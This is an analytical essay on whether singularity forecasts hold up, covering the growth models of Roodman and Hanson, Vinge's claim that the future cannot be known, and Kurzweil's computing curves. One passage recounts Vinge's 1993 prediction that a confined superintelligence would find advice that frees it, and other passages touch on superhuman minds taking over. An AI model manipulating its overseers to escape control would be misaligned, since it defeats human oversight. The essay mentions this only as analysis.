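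The model also leaves out how people respond to changing circumstances, because it fixes the share of output that goes into each kind of investment. People who expected to be far richer in ten years might save less today, or they might invest everything they could at the new rates of return. Roodman argues that fixing the shares does limited harm in a model that settles down, but more in one that diverges.

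The last is energy and natural resources, which ultimately depend on the flow of usable energy from the sun and the earth's interior. Roodman explored this in a separate simulation with no randomness and five inputs: technology, capital, population, skills and natural resources. With resources fixed, output stays nearly flat for a long time and then explodes around 1800. He then let resources renew at 0.1 percent a year and let production use them up. At first, resources renew faster than production uses them, and the extra resources bring the take-off forward by about a thousand years. But as output shoots up, resources plunge, and output falls to zero with them. The model gives resources a small weight, but it multiplies the inputs together, so output is zero once any input is gone.

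Roodman hopes that this scenario is unrealistic, partly because people would react. It is useful because it shows that an accelerating model can have a finite ending. Both versions also produce a long near-standstill followed by a sudden take-off, so someone with only the record up to the take-off would struggle to tell whether explosion or collapse came next. Roodman concludes that the human economy is unstable and that output might "spike or plunge or follow a complicated path in between". As a forecast, this excludes little except continued steady growth, which the world has had so far.

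### Growth as a series of jumps

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, starts from the usual division of history into hunting, farming and industry. He treats each as a growth mode, a long period in which the economy doubles at a constant pace, and fits the modes to two million years of estimated world output. In his simpler version, total output is a sum of exponentials, and the fastest-growing one starts tiny and eventually outgrows the rest. His preferred version adds a parameter for how gradual each transition is.

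| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, preferred version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from about 1730 | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The average errors are 1.8 and 1.7 percent. Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola had an average error of 10 percent and went to infinity in 2004, but it has fewer adjustable numbers, which makes a close fit harder.

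To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes the next speed-up will resemble a previous one. In his preferred version, farming grew about 246 times faster than hunting, and industry about 144 times faster than farming. He gets a third ratio from the fossil record, in which the largest animal brains doubled in size roughly every 34 million years, about 152 times more slowly than the hunting economy. He divides industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each ratio and gets new doubling times of 1.3, 2.3 and 2.1 weeks. He calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

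The precision is misleading, because the simple sum, which splits the industrial revolution into two smaller jumps, fits almost as well and gives 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years for the next doubling time. The same history therefore supports doubling times from just over a week to four years, depending largely on whether the industrial revolution was one jump or two.

Three ratios also constrain the next one only loosely, even if Hanson is right that they are all independent draws from one unchanging distribution. The next ratio would be equally likely to be the smallest, second smallest, third smallest or largest of the four, so it would have only a 50 percent chance of falling between the smallest and largest of the three known ratios. Without the brain-size ratio, which Hanson admits isn't directly comparable, the chance is one in three.

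Still, the method would have done fairly well once before. Dividing farming's 909-year doubling time by each of the two earlier ratios gives a doubling time of about four or six years for the era after farming. The fastest doubling on Christiano's list took 15 years. A farming-era forecaster with Hanson's figures would have been wrong by a factor of roughly three or four, compared with sixty for someone who expected farming-era growth to continue. This is a single case, and the figures come from a fit made with hindsight.

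Hanson tested the models using only the data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The preferred version predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it dated the industrial mode's takeover to 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the new doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years. Hanson concludes that the method predicts growth rates better than dates. But the industrial transition was well under way by 1900, so the test shows how well the models can project a transition already in progress, which is easier than predicting one that has not begun.

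Like Roodman's model, the preferred version predicted faster growth than has since occurred. It gives the old and new modes equal weight at the date of a transition, so growth in 2020 should have been the average of their rates, about 5.5 percent a year. The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years, and every figure in weeks depends on that doubling time.

Hanson's forecast of the next doubling time has also changed. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, June 1998) predicted a doubling time of between one month and four years, to arrive within about fifty years. The abstract of a later version of his growth-modes paper "weakly suggests" a doubling time in days. Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity*, in IEEE Spectrum, proposes machine intelligence at or above the human level as the trigger. Econlib (2008) quotes a passage from that article in which growth speeds up between 60- and 250-fold,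 reducing the doubling time from 15 years to between a week and a month. But 15 years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 it is three months. The quoted range fits the 6.3-year doubling time much better.

### How far the growth modes reach

Hanson dates the next transition by assuming that the industrial mode will last for as many doublings as an earlier mode did. His preferred way of counting doublings gives 1976 and 1996, both already past when he wrote, from the two earlier economic modes, and 2072 from the growth of brains. Another way of counting gives 2067, 2075 and 2120. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) reaches a later date by arguing that the impatience of human investors limits growth until returns become high enough that only the world's wealth limits it. Historical trends put that change about a century and a half away.

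An observer might see the next growth mode coming, because in Hanson's models a new mode exists in a small part of the economy long before it affects the total. His tentative example is the number of scientific journals, which has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. To illustrate the next transition, he supposes that the new doubling time is 2.3 weeks and that the transition is as gradual as the last one. The growth rate then rises by less than 0.4 percent of its previous value in 2040 and by 6 percent in 2041. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years. Observers would thus have about six years of warning, and the first would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year.

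In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson extends the forecast to the end of the next growth mode. Each past mode multiplied output by a few hundred, which takes eight or nine doublings. With the economy doubling every month or faster, the new mode would last "only a year or so before something else changes".

It is unclear what would change then. In a 2020 exchange with the researcher Ben Garfinkel, Roodman pointed out that Hanson's pattern, if it continues, leads to a singularity after all. If each mode is 150 times faster than the last and lasts eight doublings, a mode with a two-week doubling time lasts 16 weeks, the next about 18 hours, and the one after that about seven minutes. Infinitely many modes would fit into less than 17 weeks. Hanson does not expect an infinite series, and thinks growth would reach physical limits within a few decades at most. His forecast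 therefore covers one more mode, and how far it extends depends on limits that do not appear in the growth record.

Even if the forecast is right, a doubling time doesn't show who does the work, who owns the output or whether people are better off. Hanson has used separate arguments for these questions, including his account of a society of minds copied from human brains into software.

### The quality of the ancient data

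Both forecasts depend on how fast economies grew thousands of years ago, which nobody measured. Roodman multiplies estimates of population by estimates of income per person. For 10,000 BCE he uses four million people at $400 a year each, a standard figure for bare subsistence. Between then and 1500 he has income estimates for only a few dates, and he fills the gaps by assuming income rose and fell with population. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the land, but in Roodman's series, world income per person falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400.

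For most of the period, then, the GWP series is largely a population series, and its figures come mainly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. They wrote that they had not "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The economic historian Timothy Guinnane argues in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that the atlas's figures for years before 1500 are little more than guesses for most countries.

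To test whether such errors matter, Roodman raised all the early figures together, by a factor of up to 2.7 for the oldest, and then lowered them in the same way. The median explosion year stayed between 2043 and 2050. But this test doesn't cover an error in a single important figure, such as the one for the year 1, which would change the shape of the curve as well as its height.

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) questions the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. The classic statement of this claim is a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer, and Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to one speculative paragraph in a much older book. He also examined newer archaeological data, including population estimates from radiocarbon dates, and found that the better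 datasets fit the claim slightly worse. In his view, growth clearly sped up around the industrial revolution, but this could just as well have been a one-off transition as the continuation of an ancient trend.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested too specific a claim. B is exactly 1 if the growth rate is proportional to size, but any B above zero leads to a singularity, and Roodman's own estimate was 0.55. Roodman is right about this, but Garfinkel had also estimated B freely from population data up to 1700 and found a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which means ordinary exponential growth, and almost includes Roodman's estimate. The data up to 1700 therefore can't distinguish steady growth from the acceleration Roodman describes, and the small standard error on his B probably depends heavily on data from the last three centuries.

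Christiano, who also took part in the discussion, argued that growth must have been slower before the year 0 than after it. If population grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, the same pace over the previous 10,000 years would have meant a 13,000-fold increase, far more than anyone believes. But he granted that if the figure for the year 0 is too low by half, so that population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives an earlier increase of about 100-fold, which is much more plausible. One climate-modelling database gives an uncertainty of plus or minus 75 percent for the year 1, so an error large enough to remove the ancient acceleration is well within the range scholars consider possible.

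Because the data are so weak, the disagreement depends on which account is more plausible to begin with. Christiano prefers continuous, noisy acceleration because it is simpler and fits growth since 1500 well. Garfinkel thinks that foraging, farming and industrial societies grew in fundamentally different ways. For example, nomadic foragers could not accumulate much capital, and farming economies depended on plants and animals for nearly all their energy. He lists seven such differences between farming and industrial economies. Christiano objects that a long list makes a sudden jump less likely, since all seven would have to change at about the same time. Garfinkel answers that they seem to have, and that some probably caused others.

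Roodman has moved closer to Garfinkel's view. He finds it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and would give significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past. Hanson's forecast depends on the old data at least as much as Roodman's does. Hanson concedes in *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that the data on foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor", and two of his three ratios include the growth rate of foragers. If only the industrial revolution is reliably measured, he has one ratio left to extrapolate from.

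### The slowdown since 1960

Another problem is that the link between output and population broke in the better-measured part of the record, when birth rates fell in the twentieth century. Roodman also fitted his model to population alone, which gave a median explosion year of 2175, with a standard error of 48 years.

The recent decades count for more if history is measured in doublings rather than years. A participant in the exchange with Garfinkel pointed out that a long stretch without acceleration is weak evidence if it comes early, when it covers few doublings, and stronger evidence if it comes late. A thousand years of flat growth in the farming era covers about one doubling, while the economy has doubled roughly three times since 1960 without a lasting acceleration. Someone who expects acceleration because it used to come every doubling or two should therefore give this period a good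 deal of weight. Christiano accepts that decades of stagnation make further stagnation more likely, and his overall reading of the growth record is "maybe, maybe not".

Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, and that nobody can be sure whether this one is different. If growth slowed because more output no longer leads to more people, something other than people would have to supply the ideas for growth to accelerate again. Roodman considers AI the most plausible candidate, and economists have since included AI explicitly in growth models.

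A more cautious defence doesn't depend on any particular model. A later report from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Roodman did his work, argues that even someone who distrusts every detailed explanation of past growth should give some probability to explosive growth, because growth has sped up so much before. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* makes the related point that if history is a series of growth modes, one has to ask whether another, faster one is possible. These arguments support treating another acceleration as possible, but they provide no estimate of how fast the economy would grow afterwards, or for how long.

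Roodman draws a stronger conclusion from the same uncertainty. In his model, the average of all possible future values of GWP is infinite, so a forecaster who gives the model even a tiny weight and otherwise expects stagnation also gets an infinite average. He takes this as a reason to raise the odds of extreme outcomes. But the infinite average comes from the infinity in the equation, which he does not take literally. With any finite ceiling on output, the average would depend on the height of the ceiling, and the history of growth contains almost no information about that.

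## Did Vinge show that the world after superhuman intelligence cannot be foreseen?

The growth record contains little information about what follows the next acceleration. Other kinds of evidence might contain more, but Vernor Vinge argued that people's methods for anticipating the future will all fail once minds greater than ours exist. He did not show this, and when a group of critics examined the argument in 1998, he retreated to the weaker claim that the future would be harder to understand than before. But his original argument was right that people cannot work out in advance the particular ideas and decisions of a mind much more capable than their own.

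### The argument in steps

Vinge first made the claim in print in his 1983 piece for *Omni*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes the central passage, in which he predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own and that the world will then "pass far beyond our understanding". He was thinking partly of his fellow novelists, who he thought would need to include an intervening nuclear war in any story set more than a century ahead to keep its world intelligible.

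Ten years later, Vinge described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded" and reported that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". He put it most strongly in *Singular Visionary*, a Wired interview that Elon University dates to January 1995, where he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

Vinge never set the argument out formally, but a fair reconstruction has three premises:

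1. Once superhuman minds exist, they will drive events.
2. A lesser mind cannot model a greater one.
3. To forecast a world, one has to model the minds that drive it.

The conclusion is that human forecasts stop working when superhuman minds arrive. This follows from the three premises, so anyone who rejects it must dispute at least one of them.

Vinge stated the first premise more or less outright and supported it with an argument about speed. He supported the second mainly with comparisons to animals. He wrote that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two after the singularity, and he chose the rise of humankind. He never stated the third premise, but the argument has a gap without it, because people can sometimes forecast a process without modelling whatever drives it.

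Vinge did not keep to the conclusion himself. When *Wired* asked where he would go with a return ticket to any time, he chose fifty years ahead, by which time he thought the singularity would have happened if his ideas were right. He expected to come back with information that might be profitable. Visiting a place is easier than forecasting it, but a visitor could bring nothing back from a completely unintelligible place. In the 1993 essay, he also forecast that the world after the singularity would have extremely fast networks, and minds that could copy and merge parts of themselves.

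### Would superhuman minds drive everything?

Vinge compares the speed of three ways of solving problems. Animals mostly adapt through natural selection, which tests each variation in the real world. People can test ideas by simulating them in their heads, which is thousands of times faster. He thought machines that run such simulations even faster would speed up progress by a comparable amount.

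In the discussion he organised in 1998, Hanson doubted this. He pointed out that growth had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on growth. Hal Finney (1998), a programmer, answered that computers still supplied only a small part of the world's thinking power and might matter far more once they supplied most of it. Hanson replied that even then the economy might double every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for the change Vinge described.

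Max More expected only a "Surge" because a superintelligence would depend on slower organisations. He added that even a very fast mind has to run experiments and wait for the results. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because firms first had to reorganise their work around the machines. He concluded that the old rules would not disappear "overnight or even within years".

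If More is right, forecasts should fail at different times for different subjects. Forecasts about mathematics, which consists almost entirely of thinking, might fail long before forecasts about housing or the electricity grid. But his argument implies only that failure would be delayed, and he made an exception for a world that already had advanced robotics and nanotechnology when superintelligence arrived. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had also argued that those who advanced faster would still depend on everyone else for physical power. Vinge disagreed because he thought superhuman beings would soon have their own infrastructure.

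Michael Nielsen questioned whether greater intelligence brings control. He observed that Richard Feynman never ran for president and that people and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth. If superhuman machines wanted different things than we do, large parts of human life might stay about as predictable as they are now. Vinge found coexistence plausible and suggested that the machines might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster, but he feared that "second and third rate superhumans" might remain among us.

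Superhuman intelligence would make the whole future unforeseeable only if superhuman minds took over everything that matters to a forecast at about the same time. The fact that they would think faster does not show that this would happen.

### Goldfish, insects and people

Vinge liked to compare our grasp of superhuman minds to a goldfish's grasp of us. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly at all, not because they are lower on a single scale of intelligence. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a very wide range of claims, and much more restricted ones. Humans already have general language, so Hanson saw little reason to doubt that they could understand even new concepts of mind if someone explained them.

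Hanson added that humanity can handle more complexity than any individual, since groups run systems that no single member understands. Researchers had also learned a lot about quantum computers after only a few years of serious thought. He accepted that new kinds of mind would make the future somewhat harder to see, but he expected no sharp boundary: "our vision just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual".

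A post from July 1998, *Incomprehensible Minds*, makes a similar case. It proposes using existing concepts to imagine a "zoo" of possible minds, then working out which of them someone would want to build and which would win out in competition. Older researchers in the sciences of mind complain that each generation reinvents the same concepts under new names. This could mean that people have already found most of the important ones. Anyone who believes in incomprehensible minds must instead take the repetition as a sign that people keep rediscovering the only concepts they can grasp.

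Hanson's argument works well against the claim that people could understand nothing about a superhuman mind. It is less effective on prediction, because understanding how a mind works isn't enough to predict what it will do next. Even a complete description might not yield a prediction in time. Any general-purpose computer with enough memory can carry out the computations of any other, but a slow one simulating a fast one falls further behind the longer it runs. In a post titled *Re: The Singularity*, another participant in the July debate compared this to using an 8086, a processor from 1978, to break encryption keys that a far more advanced chip changes every day. The participant wrote that the understanding might be obsolete by the time it came but would still count as understanding.

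Finney took the comparison with animals more literally. Insects probably don't understand anything, so he asked whether the model of the world built into an insect's behaviour works for dealing with humans. A butterfly that keeps away from large animals also avoids people, some of whom would try to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have long thrived in close association with humans. Their models miss almost everything about us but capture the aspects that affect them. Finney expected that people could draw similarly simple conclusions about posthumans.

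The insect example neatly shows that a much simpler creature can predict something about a greater one. But natural selection shaped those insects' responses over many generations of contact with large animals, and people will have no such history with superhuman minds when these are new. Insects also fail to anticipate some human actions that matter greatly to them, such as the use of insecticide. People might likewise predict some of a superhuman mind's behaviour but miss the part they most need to know about.

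Nick Bostrom separated two meanings of "incomprehensible". Posthumans could be as far beyond us as we are beyond goldfish in the sense that we may be unable to imagine what their lives are like, but we might still be able to predict usefully what they do. Much of what Vinge found strange about them, such as selves that merge and divide, concerns what their lives would be like, so it is weaker evidence that nobody could forecast their behaviour.

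The same distinction applies to Vinge's evidence from science fiction. Novelists need characters whose experience readers can follow, but forecasters may only need to predict a quantity. In the email discussion, Damien Sullivan imagined human beings dissolving into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist noticed only a modest increase in national output. He also argued that companies are already superhuman in what they can design, since no one person fully understands a Boeing 747. Airlines can still forecast passenger numbers without that understanding.

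### If nothing could be foreseen

Bostrom objects that complete unpredictability would remove any reason to steer towards a better outcome. This means that people who try to make the singularity go well can't consistently believe the strong claim, though the claim could still be true. Vinge was one of those people. In 1993 he compared humanity to someone about to start an avalanche, who can choose the initial conditions but may not know which nudge is right. He then proposed research projects on amplifying human intelligence, hoping to find safer routes. He ended up unsure that they were any safer, but even to be unsure which route is safer, he had to assume that the choice makes some difference one could learn about.

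Even people who only half believe the strong claim may act differently because of it. A text from the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, describes how people who treat the coming decades as unknowable start to admire haste, so that behaviour they once thought reckless becomes "swift and decisive action". Hanson similarly complained that the word "unknowable" stopped intelligent people from thinking beyond a certain point. Some of Vinge's fans told others off for trying, and Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke them. Vinge did not quite do that, but he answered that he enjoyed such speculation himself and that it is "a matter of life and death" if the transition is slow.

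Some of the sceptics objected more carefully. In July 1998 Hanson offered one of his own papers as an example of mathematical predictions about behaviour after the singularity. Clemmensen (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, praised the paper but said that it began from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about how a superintelligence would be built and what it would want. This is a good criticism of anyone who presents such a result as an unconditional forecast. The result can still be correct as a conditional forecast, and readers can see from it which assumptions to check as evidence comes in.

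### What Vinge conceded

Hanson mainly argued that a human-level mind could understand higher minds in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He gave some reasons for his intuition to the contrary, then apologised because several of them depended on assumptions about what superhuman minds would be like. Such assumptions are awkward for a defence of unknowability, because each one, if right, is knowledge about those minds.

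Vinge's own view had also softened over the previous five or ten years. He could now imagine a superhuman being whose self-aware part was no deeper than a human's, but which drew on a vast unconscious organisation that collected and correlated information. He called this situation "fairly imaginable", since from outside such a being might seem a lot like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

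Vinge still felt drawn to the strong version of the claim, but he called the mild version "very credible". In the mild version, superhuman progress is only harder to understand than earlier progress. In his 2005 talk, he again made a comparison, calling what lies beyond the singularity "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before".

The change of wording matters a lot to forecasters, because no forecast of an unknowable future could be better supported than any other. If the future is only less knowable, forecasters should widen their ranges, but Vinge doesn't say by how much or for which subjects.

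Hanson had tried to focus the discussion by limiting it to Vinge's concept, but on 16 September 1998 he gave up in frustration. As far as he could tell, Vinge just meant that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon superhumans would arrive and how fast things would change afterwards, but he did not treat them as part of the concept and, in Hanson's view, was unwilling to defend them.

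Hanson had a point. Vinge had just told the list that his two remaining claims left the form of the post-human environment "not at all specified or restricted", and critics can't test a claim that is compatible with every outcome. In the same message, Vinge ranked some scenarios, though he called doing so foolish. He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff from networks of many small devices, and the second most likely was no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage complex software. These are ordinary forecasts about whether and how a singularity would happen, and he gave no such ranking for the world afterwards.

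### Popper and the knowledge nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper had a different argument for the limits of prediction, one that doesn't require superhuman minds. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked the belief that history follows laws that could be used to predict its course. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow. So nobody can predict the course of history to the extent that it depends on that growth.

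The argument depends mostly on its second step. Predicting a discovery completely requires stating it, and anyone who can state it and give the grounds for believing it has already made it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates this in *After Virtue* (1981) with a person in the Stone Age who predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is. By describing the rim, the spokes and the hub, the forecaster invents the wheel, so nobody can invent it in the next ten years.

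Popper argued only that a society cannot predict the content of knowledge it doesn't yet have. He applied this to people, calculating machines, and groups of predictors working together, so a superhuman AI couldn't predict its own later discoveries either. But we can still predict that someone will make a discovery of a certain general kind, or work out what would follow from it. We can also show that some things are impossible, whatever anyone discovers. Popper said that his argument was compatible with conditional predictions in the social sciences, such as those of economics.

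*Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that on 5 December 2026 the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a Chinese translation of a podcast conversation, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicts that many models around the world will become very good at mathematics and will probably find serious flaws in existing systems. He can base this prediction on the trend in mathematical ability, but he cannot say what the next flaw will be, because a sufficiently exact description of it would already be the discovery.

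Popper's argument gives Vinge only limited support. It was as true in 1900 as it will be in 2050, so it does not show that the arrival of superhuman minds is a special boundary. But it matters more as discovery speeds up. If superhuman minds made a century's worth of discoveries in a year, next year's science would be about as hard to predict as the next century's is now.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

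In *Belief in Intelligence*, on Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what his belief that the chess champion Garry Kasparov is a highly intelligent player lets him predict, given that he can't predict Kasparov's moves. Suppose Kasparov plays an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two levels of skill apart, so in any given position he would guess the same move for either of them. But because he believes Kasparov is the better player, he can predict that Kasparov will probably win.

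In chess, a wider gap in ability makes the winner easier to predict, even though the stronger player's moves are no easier to guess. Under the standard Elo system, a player's expected share of the points in a game depends on the difference between the two players' ratings. A rating lead of 200 gives an expected score of 76 percent, a lead of 400 gives 91 percent, and a lead of 800 gives 99 percent. At his peak rating of 2851, Kasparov could expect about 88 percent against a player rated 2500, the rating needed to become a grandmaster.

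Chess poses a problem for the third premise, that forecasting a world requires a model of the minds that drive it, because one can forecast the result of a game without being able to reproduce the winner's thinking. The second premise still holds in a limited form. Anyone who could work out all of Kasparov's moves in advance could play them and be as strong as Kasparov. Popper made a similar point about discoveries, that predicting them in full takes the same ability as making them.

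A commenter in *seq rerun belief in intelligence*, a later discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, objects that nothing here is special to intelligence. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but in 10,000 tosses the share of heads will almost certainly lie between 48 and 52 percent. The commenter is right that outcomes can be easier to predict than steps for different reasons. The coin prediction works because variations average out, and it would fail if someone bent the coin. A strong chess player picks moves because they lead to a win and adjusts when the opponent does something unexpected, so a prediction that the player will win can survive a good deal of interference. In both cases, though, someone who cannot predict the steps may still be able to predict the outcome.

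Vinge made a prediction of this type in 1993, when considering whether people could keep a superintelligence safely locked up. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than its keepers, so that a year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for them. He had "little doubt" that over some years of its own time the prisoner would come up with advice that happened to set it free. Vinge doesn't say what the advice would be, and his prediction doesn't depend on knowing that.

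Vinge's 1998 replies contain another example. He recalled suggesting that, after a singularity, it might be possible to attain any goal that people can state and whose success they can measure. This suggestion does not specify the methods. He accepted that Nielsen had found some good counterexamples among goals that physics or the theory of computation rules out.

Chess, however, is a favourable case for prediction. The rules allow only three results, both players want to win, and thousands of earlier games show who is stronger. If Yudkowsky did not know whether Kasparov was trying to win or lose, he could infer much less about the result from Kasparov's skill. For a superhuman mind, the goal may be the main thing in doubt, and there will be no record of earlier behaviour when the first one appears. The chess example shows that greater intelligence does not by itself make outcomes unpredictable,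 but not that we know enough about the goals and the rules to predict them.

### Could policy move the horizon?

Near the end of the 1998 discussion, Michael Lorrey argued that a singularity is a horizon whose position depends on the observer. He thought some people at the time already found internet culture superhumanly incomprehensible. He argued that human intelligence would rise as people approached the singularity, so they should be able to see further ahead and would never reach it.

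Vinge agreed that "horizon" was the better word for someone who became superhuman along the way. He preferred "singularity" partly because he expected a change too large for the natural flexibility of the human mind. He also doubted that the person at the end would be the same one who started. He didn't think the image of a moving horizon fitted a change as great as that from embryo to child, even if a child could be called just an enhanced embryo.

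If the horizon depends partly on the gap between human forecasters and the minds that drive events, governments might be able to move it by limiting that gap. Altman suggested something like this in an *a16z* podcast episode released on 6 December 2026, saying that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity" and that AI may need limits. Sanders describes the proposal as a cap on how far models may exceed human intelligence, so that people can "still understand and make good predictions about the future". Altman didn't think the limit had to last forever, "because I think people will get smarter". Lorrey had argued something similar.

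*Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the proposal differently, as limits shared by AI companies on how fast AI can improve itself. Altman spoke of both "how fast and how far", but the two limits would affect forecasts differently. A limit on how far AI can go would keep the machines' decisions closer to what people can follow. With a limit on speed, AI would eventually become just as advanced, but people would have longer to observe it and correct their forecasts. Suppose forecasters can see two doublings of AI capability ahead. If capability doubles every six months, they can see one year ahead, and if it doubles every two years, they can see four. The slower pace gives them three more years of warning but doesn't let them foresee more advanced machines.

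Altman is more willing to predict outcomes than steps. He told his interviewers that he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029, but he expects AI to make society much richer and end the common cold. According to 凤凰网, he thinks the order of events may be very hard to predict while the trend is clear. A year earlier, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "we are past the event horizon" and likewise forecast that in the 2030s intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" and people would still love their families and swim in lakes. These forecasts might be right, but he has nothing like a chess rating to show how much confidence they deserve.

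To detect a limit of this kind, researchers would also need a way to tell whether people can still predict well. One possibility would be to collect forecasts made a year ahead and check whether they still do better than uninformed guesses. A decline in that advantage would suggest that the horizon was getting closer, although each result would come a year after the forecasts were made.

Vinge would probably have doubted that such a limit could last. In 1993 he argued that advances in automation bring such large economic and military advantages that laws forbidding them only ensure that someone else gets them first. A forecast that relies on Altman's limit therefore assumes that companies and governments will keep to it. To judge whether they would, forecasters can draw on a long record of how human institutions behave under competitive pressure.

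## What do Kurzweil's curves project, and how have his dates held up?

Vinge used trends to forecast the arrival of superhuman minds but doubted that they would be much use afterwards. Ray Kurzweil expects his trends to continue through the Singularity, and he uses them to describe the world after it. His curves are exponential, so they contain no singular date. He gets 2045 by choosing a level of computing power that he considers transformative and finding when the curve reaches it. His forecast of human-level AI by 2029 looked good in late 2026. The rest of his record is weaker, and independent graders judged most of his predictions for 2019 wrong.

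### From the price of computing to 2045

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) gives two main rates for his law of accelerating returns. The rate of "paradigm shift", or change in basic technical approach, doubles every decade. The amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about every year, and this doubling time shrinks because a more useful technology attracts more research money.

Kurzweil thinks forecasters wrongly extend the current pace of change in a straight line. In 1990, biochemists had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many doubted that anyone could finish the job in fifteen years. But if the amount sequenced doubles every year, it grows from one ten-thousandth to the whole genome in a little over thirteen years. The project finished in 2003.

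Applied to paradigm shifts, the same reasoning projects about 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the pace of the year 2000. (If the pace rises smoothly and doubles every decade, the total is closer to 15,000.) Nobody can measure a year of progress, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against this figure. The curve also rises smoothly through 2045, with the pace of change at 16 times that of 2000 in 2040, about 23 times in 2045 and 32 times in 2050.

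The date comes from a separate calculation about hardware, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs from the book. It has three main steps:

1. A human brain performs about 10^16 calculations a second. Ten billion people, which rounds the world's population up, would together perform 10^26.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations a second, and the world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. Each year's new hardware will then perform 10^26 calculations a second, as much as all human brains together.
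3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations a second. The new hardware of a single year will then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

The figure for the brain is very uncertain. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, says that four methods, all based on working models of particular brain regions, give estimates between 10^14 and 10^16, and that he uses the highest to be conservative. A hundredfold error would shift the projected date by less than seven years, because a quantity that doubles every year grows a hundredfold in that time.

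Kurzweil does not place the Singularity at the second step, because he thinks intelligence would not yet have expanded profoundly enough. AI Impacts finds it unclear why adding humanity's worth of computing every year would not itself be disruptive. It suggests that the billionfold figure makes more sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened.

The third step, from 10^17 to 10^26 in about thirteen years, also requires a very fast pace of thirty doublings, or one every five months. Kurzweil's book gives one doubling a year for 2005, so the date depends on his claim that the doubling time will keep shrinking. *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, The New Republic's review of his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, puts the growth in computing power at 20 quadrillion times in 80 years, an even slower average of one doubling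 about every 18 months.

The table shows how the date changes with the threshold and the pace, assuming the second step comes true in 2032 and spending stays at $1 trillion a year.

| New computing each year, compared with all human brains | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every year | Doubling every 18 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 2032 | 2032 | 2032 |
| A thousand times | 2036 | 2042 | 2047 |
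| A million times | 2041 | 2052 | 2062 |
| A billion times | 2045 | 2062 | 2077 |
| A trillion times | 2049 | 2072 | 2092 |

At Kurzweil's pace of growth, a threshold a thousand times higher or lower moves the date by only about four years, so he can fairly say that the exact threshold makes little difference if growth is that fast. At the average pace of the last 80 years, the same change moves the date by fifteen years.

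Kurzweil agrees that computers will need the right software as well as hardware, and he expected that software to come from studying the brain. The resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, and working models of brain regions followed soon after the data. He forecast effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. By the end of the 2020s, he expected a computer to pass the Turing test, in which judges must be unable to tell a machine from a person in conversation. AI Impacts objects that the argument shows brain research is speeding up, but not that it will finish in time.

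### Why the Singularity always looks near

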